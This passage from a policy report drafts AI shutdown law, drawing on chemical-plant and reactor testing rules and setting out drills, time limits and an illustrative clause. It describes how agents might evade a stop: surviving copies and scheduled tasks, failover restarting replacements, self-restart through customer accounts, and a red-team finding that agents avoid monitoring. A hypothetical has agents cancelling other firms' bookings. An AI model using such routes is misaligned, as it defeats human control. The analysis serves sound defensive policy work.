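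**Chemical plants.** OSHA's process-safety rule, 29 C.F.R. § 1910.119(j), requires employers to inspect and test emergency shutdown systems. The interval must follow the manufacturer's recommendations and good engineering practice rather than a fixed number of months, and must be shorter if experience shows the need. For each test, the employer must record the date, the tester's name, the equipment's serial number, what the tester did and the result. The employer must fix equipment that is outside its acceptable limits before using it again, or promptly if other measures keep the plant safe in the meantime.

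This approach suits an industry with decades of manufacturers' data. AI has no comparable body of experience, so "good engineering practice" would mean whatever the leading companies already did.

Sanderson, a chicken processor whose plant used ammonia, argued that the testing duty did not apply to its compressor cut-outs and emergency stops, according to the judgment of the Fifth Circuit (2020), a federal appeals court. SAFTENG's *A chicken processor loses its appeal regarding MI procedures* reports that the company lost. Because a company can litigate over whether an emergency stop is part of an "emergency shutdown system", an AI testing rule should list the stop points it covers.

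The most exact requirements come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its *General Electric BWR/6 STS* sets out model operating conditions for one type of boiling-water reactor, and each plant adapts the numbers for its own licence. In an emergency, the reactor drives control rods into its core to stop the nuclear reaction. Every 31 days, operators move each withdrawn rod at least one notch to show that it isn't stuck. The plant can do this partial test while running.

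Operators also time the rods over their full travel, starting when the control valves lose power. Under the model conditions, a rod must reach the first measured position within 0.30 seconds, the second within 0.78 seconds and the third within 1.40 seconds. Up to 14 rods may be somewhat slower, but the conditions limit how many slow rods may be next to one another, because a cluster could leave one part of the core too active. A rod that is much too slow counts as broken. Operators time every rod after refuelling or a long shutdown, and a sample every 200 days of full operation. They also retest any rod after work that could affect its speed.

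The interval used to be 120 days. NRC's *Notice of Availability of Model Application Concerning Technical Specifications Improvement* (2004) allowed plants to lengthen it if their records showed the rods were highly reliable. In return, the share of slow rods allowed in a sample fell from 20% to 7.5%. Each sample must contain at least a tenth of the rods, and operators should choose different ones each time. An AI regulator could use the same bargain, starting with short intervals and lengthening them only for companies with a good test record.

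The reactor has a second shutdown system, which pumps a boron solution into the core and doesn't depend on the rods. Some of its parts use explosive charges, so operators check every 31 days that the circuit to each charge is intact. They also test the flow into the reactor about every 18 months.

The NRC's rule for missed tests may be the most valuable one for AI, because it doesn't let operators keep running a reactor on the assumption that an untested shutdown system works. If operators miss a test, the plant counts as failing the requirement. They get at least 24 hours after discovering the mistake to do the test, if they reasonably expect to pass it. If the rods then fail to meet their speed requirements, the reactor must shut down within 12 hours. Under H.R. 9917, by contrast, the government would check a shutdown only after a company reported that it had carried out an order.

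### A test programme for AI

The intervals and pass marks below are suggestions, since nobody has enough data to calculate them. The schedule combines frequent tests of the parts with less frequent tests of the whole.

| Test | When | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Partial drill at each stop point | Weekly, and before each update goes live | Every stop point works within its time limit |
| Repeated trials on an isolated copy | Before release and after each major change | No failures in 299 varied trials, or at most one in 473 |
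| Full drill on part of the live service | Every three months, unannounced | No action after the time limit, no surviving tasks, and the fallback works |
| Test against an agent told to evade the stop | Yearly, and for each new model | None of the agent's actions gets through |

**Partial drills** can mostly run automatically. A script starts a harmless agent, stops it at one control point, and checks from outside that it can no longer act. The company repeats this for the inference servers, the agent's program, each type of credential and each cloud account. One test should run at twice the recent peak load, as in the trading rule.

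**Full drills** start with an authenticated order and end with a controlled restart. They should include the people who would have to decide and every other company that controls a stop point. They also need a pass mark. The proposed British amendment required exercises without one, so an exercise that left half the system running would have satisfied it.

Full drills on live systems interrupt service to customers and could cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Companies can limit this by having the fallback ready first and stopping the system in one region, or for a small share of customers, at a time. If a critical service can't tolerate even that, its fallback is probably inadequate. The company can drill the rest of the system on a full-scale copy, but it then has to show that the copy matches the live version.

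**The time to halt** runs from receipt of the order to the system's last action, as in an AI category 0 stop. Suppose 999 agents stop after 20 seconds and one continues for an hour. The average is under 24 seconds, even though the slowest agent had an hour to do damage. The company should therefore report the longest time and which part of the system caused it. If one outside service accepts revoked credentials until they expire after six minutes, the system takes six minutes to stop, however quickly the servers shut down.

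**Searching for surviving copies and tasks** is harder, because an operator's list of its agents may omit the one that escaped. Searchers should also check cloud bills, network traffic and the logs of outside services. They also have to wait long enough for scheduled tasks to run, since a test that ends at noon will miss a job set for midnight.

An outside team can measure how thorough the search is by hiding harmless decoys beforehand, such as scheduled jobs, sub-agents and spare credentials. Suppose it hides 50 decoys and the operator finds 47 of them (94%), along with 94 real leftovers. If the real leftovers were as easy to find as the decoys, there were about 100 in total, and about six remain. Real leftovers may be harder to find than decoys, so the true number could be higher.

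**Retests after changes** need a definition of "change" that includes a new model version, a new tool or type of credential, a move to another cloud region, and any alteration to failover or to the stop itself. The company should have to run a partial drill before releasing any of these changes and a full drill after the larger ones. EU trading firms already have to record when they made each material change to their trading software, who made it and who approved it. With a similar record for an AI system, investigators could work out which update broke a stop.

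A failed test should have an automatic consequence, as it does for a reactor. The company could have a day to repair the stop and repeat the test. If the stop had not passed by then, the company would have to withdraw the agents' ability to act through the affected stop point until a retest succeeded. Without such a rule, a company could record the same failure every quarter and keep running the agents.

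### Independent witnesses and the agreements of late 2026

The people who run a drill have reasons to want it to succeed. An independent witness should therefore choose the date, hide the decoys, read the raw logs and report failures directly to the regulator. Existing rules are weaker. The rule for chemical plants requires a compliance audit every three years, but the audit needs only "at least one person knowledgeable in the process", who can be an employee.

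AI companies began giving outsiders much better access in late 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing evaluators inside the leading companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. Perez finds that the September proposals address the pace of development but leave open how to stop a system that is already running. He would give independent evaluators a legally enforceable right to the evidence that a stop depends on.

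The agreements that followed granted some of this access. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its employees. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each within an agreed scope. Evaluators with this access could witness a shutdown drill, but access alone does not oblige a company to hold one. METR's October report on OpenAI, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. This mainly concerns whether staff would notice that they needed to stop an agent, and a separate test is needed to show whether the agent would then stop.

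The auditors' role is even less settled. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Those standards could require auditors to witness at least one full shutdown drill a year at each company and to publish the longest time a system took to halt.

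## Writing the clause: statute, regulation and technical standard

An enforceable shutdown rule needs a lot of detail, and some of it will change often. Legislatures usually divide such rules among a statute, regulations that an agency issues under it, and technical standards that expert committees write.

### What belongs at each level

A drafter can decide whether a detail belongs in the statute, a regulation or a technical standard by asking who should settle it and how often it will change. Whether a stop includes training belongs in the statute, because it is a political choice about how far a government may reach into a company and the answer should be stable. The number of seconds a company has to stop belongs in a regulation, because it depends on the technology and an agency can revise it faster than a legislature can. Engineers should work out how to measure those seconds across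 several firms' logs, so the method belongs in a technical standard.

| Level | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The duty, what it applies to, who may order a stop, and the penalties | A stop includes training |
| Regulation | Thresholds and time limits | The last action comes within 60 seconds |
| Technical standard | Test methods | How to find the last action in the logs of outside services |

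The AI Kill Switch Act rightly puts the duty, the emergency power and the penalties in the statute. But under the U.S. House text, only a set of voluntary standards must explain how to shut a system down. The binding rule is allowed but not required to define shutdown.

American drafters also have to choose between federal and state law. Lieu wants the House and Senate to pass his bill before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast. As introduced, another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Under that wording, a state could probably still require a stop capability, but perhaps not an outside audit of a drill or a report of a failed drill. According to one sponsor's summary of 19 November, the bill would instead let states keep laws that protect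 people more, but no new bill text had followed.

### Two ways a standard gains legal force

In the United States, a law can incorporate a private standard by reference, which makes compliance compulsory. LawNext's *Third Circuit rules that UpCodes publication of incorporated building standards is likely* (2026) describes an example from construction. ASTM, a private standards organisation, writes standards for steel and aluminium. The International Building Code incorporates them, and Philadelphia and many other places have adopted the code.

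A law that incorporates a technical standard normally adopts a particular edition, which may become outdated. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), ASTM has updated nine of the ten standards at issue, but the 2018 building code uses the older versions.

EU standards are voluntary, but companies that follow them gain a legal advantage. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asks the European standards bodies for a "harmonised" standard, reviews the result against the law, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it is adequate. As with machinery, meeting the cited standard creates a presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks the product breaks the law has to prove it.

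The first such standard for the AI Act, on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Public comment on the draft standard covering human oversight and the "safe state" had closed a week earlier.

For shutdown tests, the EU method is the better starting point because a company can adopt an improved test without waiting for a new law. But the presumption could protect a company whose stop does not work, so a shutdown law should end the presumption as soon as a stop fails in a drill or an emergency.

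### Delay, industry influence and public access

Waiting for a standard can delay the law. A presentation from the Council of the EU shows that the Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later moved to August 2026. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several might not arrive until April 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, gives the late standards as one reason for amending the AI Act. The amendment delayed the "stop" button duty by 16 months for the uses the Act lists.

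European institutions have tried to fill the gap. The Commission began drafting fallback guidelines, and Spain's supervisor, AESIA, issued its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) as interim advice. CEN and CENELEC asked a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Guidance helps companies that are willing to follow it, but it isn't binding. A statute can avoid this problem by including default time limits that apply until an agency replaces them.

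Industry influence is harder to remove, because the companies that know most about stopping AI systems would also benefit from an easy test. The European Ombudsman questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the drafting was. The Commission replied that it reviews every finished standard and cites only those it assesses positively. Groups outside industry also take part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes contributions from ANEC, a consumer organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* records that the European Trade Union Confederation attended a committee meeting.

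Attendance is weak evidence of influence, however, and the group formed to speed up the drafts consists of "already-active experts", which saves time but disadvantages newcomers. Limiting what the committee decides is safer. If the law sets the pass mark and the standard describes only how to measure whether a system meets it, an industry-dominated committee can do less damage.

People may also have to pay to read the rules. Germany's DIN sells the draft on human oversight, though Britain's BSI let people read and comment on it online. In the United States, the for-profit website UpCodes published ten ASTM standards that had been incorporated into law. It had no licence, and ASTM sued. In April 2026 a federal appeals court refused to order UpCodes to take the standards down while the case continues, because it found that publishing them was probably fair use. The Reporters Committee's *ASTM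 v. UpCodes, Inc* notes that another appeals court had already ruled for a nonprofit that published incorporated standards.

Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that a publisher cannot make copying fair just by claiming a lofty purpose. Copying could also reduce the sales that help standards organisations pay for drafting. A government that relies on a private standard could pay for free public access. It should in any case keep the definitions and time limits in the law itself, where anyone can read them.

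### Perez's proposed architecture

Perez ends his article by proposing a reform in two layers. The first would make it more likely that someone can stop a dangerous system, and the second would limit the harm if the attempt fails.

Perez would require whoever controls a stop point to remain able to halt the system there and to do so when ordered. The party that decides on a shutdown can be different from the one that carries it out, so a regulator without access to a server could order the cloud firm to shut it down. Before deployment, all the firms involved would need a binding plan for a joint stop.

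An agency could also issue emergency orders to cloud firms, model hosts and operators of the gateways that carry agents' requests to their tools. It could do so when serious harm is imminent, without waiting for an incident to occur. Each order would specify the conditions for resuming operations and who may certify that the company has met them.

Good orders depend on evidence, so an AI system's provider would give its testing records to businesses that use the system. Outside evaluators could inspect models, dispute the developer's findings and get an answer from the regulator. Existing arrangements are weaker. The EU's scientific panel can raise an alert about a model but cannot compel access to it. From 2027 to 2030, a Connecticut pilot will let up to five approved organisations verify AI models, but participation is voluntary.

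Perez proposes two safeguards in case a stop fails, in addition to manual controls, fallback services and delays before irreversible actions. The regulator would need its own plan for working without the systems it may order stopped. Individuals would have a right to keep copies of critical medical and financial records where no agent could reach them.

Drafters would still have to make many of the hardest choices. Perez's emergency orders expire after "a short statutory period", but he does not specify its length, or how serious and imminent the harm must be. He does not settle whether certification should be compulsory or how the public should oversee the evaluators. He criticises the EU for not defining a "safe state" but does not define one himself, and he does not propose a time limit for a stop or a test schedule.

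### An illustrative clause

The clause below is this report's own illustration, not the text of any law or bill. Its numbers are starting points.

1. *Duty.* Anyone with the technical means to halt all or part of a covered system is a controller. A controller must maintain that ability, and must stop the system and bring it to a safe state when the Authority orders it. A controller must also take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm from a failed stop.

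2. *Covered system.* A covered system is a model above a threshold of computing power or measured capability that regulations set, every copy or modified version of it, and every program that carries out its outputs. The definition applies during training and testing as well as after release.

3. *Stop.* To stop a system is to end its ability to act and, except in category 2, its computation, and to prevent either from resuming without a human decision. "Ability to act" means every credential, connection and channel through which the system affects anything outside itself. An order must list the copies it covers and specify a category:
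   - Category 0: the controller ends both at once.
   - Category 1: the controller blocks new tasks at once, finishes or reverses open ones, and then ends both.
   - Category 2: the controller ends the ability to act at once and keeps the model loaded in isolation.

4. *Time limits.* These limits apply until regulations replace them, and run from the controller's receipt of an authenticated order. In category 0, computation must end within 60 seconds, and no action may pass its commit point after that. The commit point is the moment after which the system can no longer undo the action by itself. Category 1 allows ten minutes and then becomes category 0. In category 2, the ability to act must end within 60 seconds, and the stop becomes category 0 after 24 hours or if the system acts again.

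5. *Safe state.* A system is in a safe state when it takes no action, a named person has a list of its unfinished tasks, and no essential service has fallen below its legal minimum because of the stop. In categories 0 and 1, the stop must also hold without any program running. The controller must prove that the system is in a safe state.

6. *Orders.* The Authority may order a stop if it reasonably suspects that a covered system is causing serious harm, or will do so before ordinary proceedings could finish. An order lasts three days. The Authority may renew it for up to 30 days at a time on fresh evidence that the danger outweighs the harm from the stop. A new order on the same facts counts as a renewal. An appeal does not suspend an order.

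7. *Testing.* Each controller must test its stop weekly and before any change goes live. All controllers must hold a joint, unannounced drill every three months. The pass mark is compliance with sections 4 and 5. A controller that fails has one day to pass a retest, and otherwise must end the system's ability to act through the failed part. The Authority must presume that a controller following an approved standard tests properly, until a stop fails.

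8. *Records.* For one year, or longer if the Authority gives reasons, the controller must keep the exact version it stopped, its logs, its task list and a list of its credentials where the system cannot change them.

9. *Restart.* A system may restart only after the controller has corrected the hazard that led to the stop, or shown that none existed, and has tested the exact version that will run. While an order is in force, the Authority must also agree.

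10. *Penalties and revision.* A controller that misses a time limit under an order is liable for up to $20 million a day. A later repair may reduce the penalty but does not cancel it. A breach of the last sentence of section 1 carries a penalty only if the controller knew of the danger. The Authority must review all thresholds, limits and approved standards every year, and they stay in force until it replaces them.

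### The reasons for each choice

The definition of a controller depends on technical means because SB 1047's phrase "controlled by a developer" left cloud firms and developers room to argue about who had control. The clause also binds licensees directly, much as California's AI Transparency Act already does for labelling. As Perez notes, a licensee must itself stop using the system once the provider revokes its licence.

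Covering systems in testing removes the doubt about whether a law would apply to the break-in at Hugging Face. The threshold is based on capability because of Newsom's objection that a smaller model can be dangerous too. "Stop" refers to both computation and the ability to act because ending one may not end the other. The reference to a human decision excludes automatic restarts.

The time limits are in the statute as defaults so that a late regulation cannot postpone the duty. The controller has to prove a safe state because it has the logs. Reasonable suspicion is a low standard, but it supports only a three-day order, and the expiry rule prevents the Authority from keeping a system stopped by failing to answer.

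The approved standard describes the tests but cannot relax the limits. The weekly test finds simple faults, while the joint drill also finds faults between firms. Records of the exact version let investigators reproduce the fault. Testing the version that will restart prevents a company from repairing one model and releasing another. The penalty rule deliberately omits the AI Kill Switch Act's 30-day exception for technical defects.

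### One provider, two clouds and a licensee

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells freight-booking agents built on its own model, which meets the threshold. Larkfield runs the model on two clouds, Alder and Birch. A shipping firm, Tarn, runs a licensed copy on its own servers and has fine-tuned it. The agents begin cancelling other companies' port bookings, and the Authority orders a category 0 stop of every copy and modified version.

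| Event | Result under the clause |
|---|---|
| Larkfield halts all its running copies on both clouds after 35 seconds | In time |
| Birch's failover software treats the halt as a crash and starts replacements, which run until 80 seconds after the order | Larkfield is 20 seconds late |
| Larkfield continues to fine-tune a new version on Birch | Breach, because the clause covers modified versions in training |
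| Tarn receives its order two minutes after Larkfield and stops its copy 50 seconds later | In time |

Tarn's fine-tuning makes no difference, because a modified version is still covered. The result is clear but unsatisfactory, because Tarn complied even though its copy ran for 170 seconds after the first order. The Authority should send all the orders at once, and a joint drill would test whether it can.

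Lawyers would also dispute whether Larkfield is a controller of Tarn's copy. The copy checks Larkfield's licence server every hour and stops if it gets no valid reply. Larkfield would say that the check is a billing tool, far too slow for a 60-second limit. The Authority would answer that Larkfield has the technical means to halt the copy and is therefore one of its controllers. The Authority has the better reading, but adopting it would encourage Larkfield to remove the check, which is a useful backup. An amendment could require a company to use a slow control promptly without holding it to the 60-second limit.

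The commit point is also open to argument. One agent books a port slot just before Larkfield revokes its credentials, and the port allows free cancellation for ten minutes. Larkfield would argue that the booking passed its commit point when the agent could no longer cancel it, which was within the limit. The Authority could argue that the booking became final only when the cancellation period ended. Larkfield's reading fits the words better, but it would let the company leave a harmful booking in place. Regulations could require staff to cancel such actions by other means.

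Suppose a hospital runs short of medicine after the stop because Tarn's agents had arranged its deliveries. The system is not in a safe state, so Tarn is in breach under a literal reading, even if the hospital neglected its own fallback. Tarn would argue that the hospital's neglect, not the stop, caused the shortage. A separate duty on hospitals to maintain a fallback would help settle who is responsible.

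Tarn might also have trained a small model on answers from Larkfield's model. The small model contains none of the original weights, so it is probably not a "modified version", though it may have learned the same fault. The clause would cover it only if it met the threshold itself. A legislature that wanted to cover such models would have to add them expressly.

### The case against precision

Detailed rules go out of date, and companies can satisfy a rule's wording without achieving its purpose. A company might train a model just below a threshold, or pass every required weekly test and stop looking for other faults.

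*Building an Off Switch for AI* (Hadfield, 2023) recommends starting with much less detail. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's training data, size, known capabilities, test results and safeguards to a national registry. Selling, buying or giving away an unregistered model would be illegal. Hadfield argues that governments did not yet know which limits and tests to impose, and that a registry would build the expertise to add them later. Cancelling a registration would work as an off switch because the developer would lose access to customers and investors. Customers would have to check registrations, much as employers check work permits, so enforcement would not depend on the government alone.

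A registry could be useful, and Hadfield's argument is a good reason not to fix every number permanently. But a model can keep running after it loses its customers, and the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in had none. Regulators also know more than they did in 2023, for example about how fast a large developer can halt its models.

Limits on results stay useful longer than lists of devices. The clause's phrase "every credential, connection and channel" would cover the shared software store missing from Perez's list, if the store was outside the system. A limit on the last action is also hard to satisfy with paperwork alone, because an agent that is still acting breaks it regardless of what is written in the company's manual. Companies could still delay the start of the clock by making their channel for receiving orders slow, so the regulations should count an order as received when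 it reaches the agreed channel.

An annual review lets the limits change with the technology. It also gives companies a yearly chance to lobby for weaker limits, so the Authority should publish its evidence for each change. If the old limits stay in force until new ones replace them, a missed review does not suspend the duty.

The general duty to take reasonable steps covers dangers that nobody listed. If Larkfield learned that its agents could restart themselves through a customer's account, it could not ignore the problem just because no test looked for it. But "reasonable steps" is vague, so heavy fines for breaching the duty would again raise the problem of fair notice. The clause therefore penalises a breach of this duty only when the company knew of the danger, and imposes automatic liability only for missed time limits that anyone can check.
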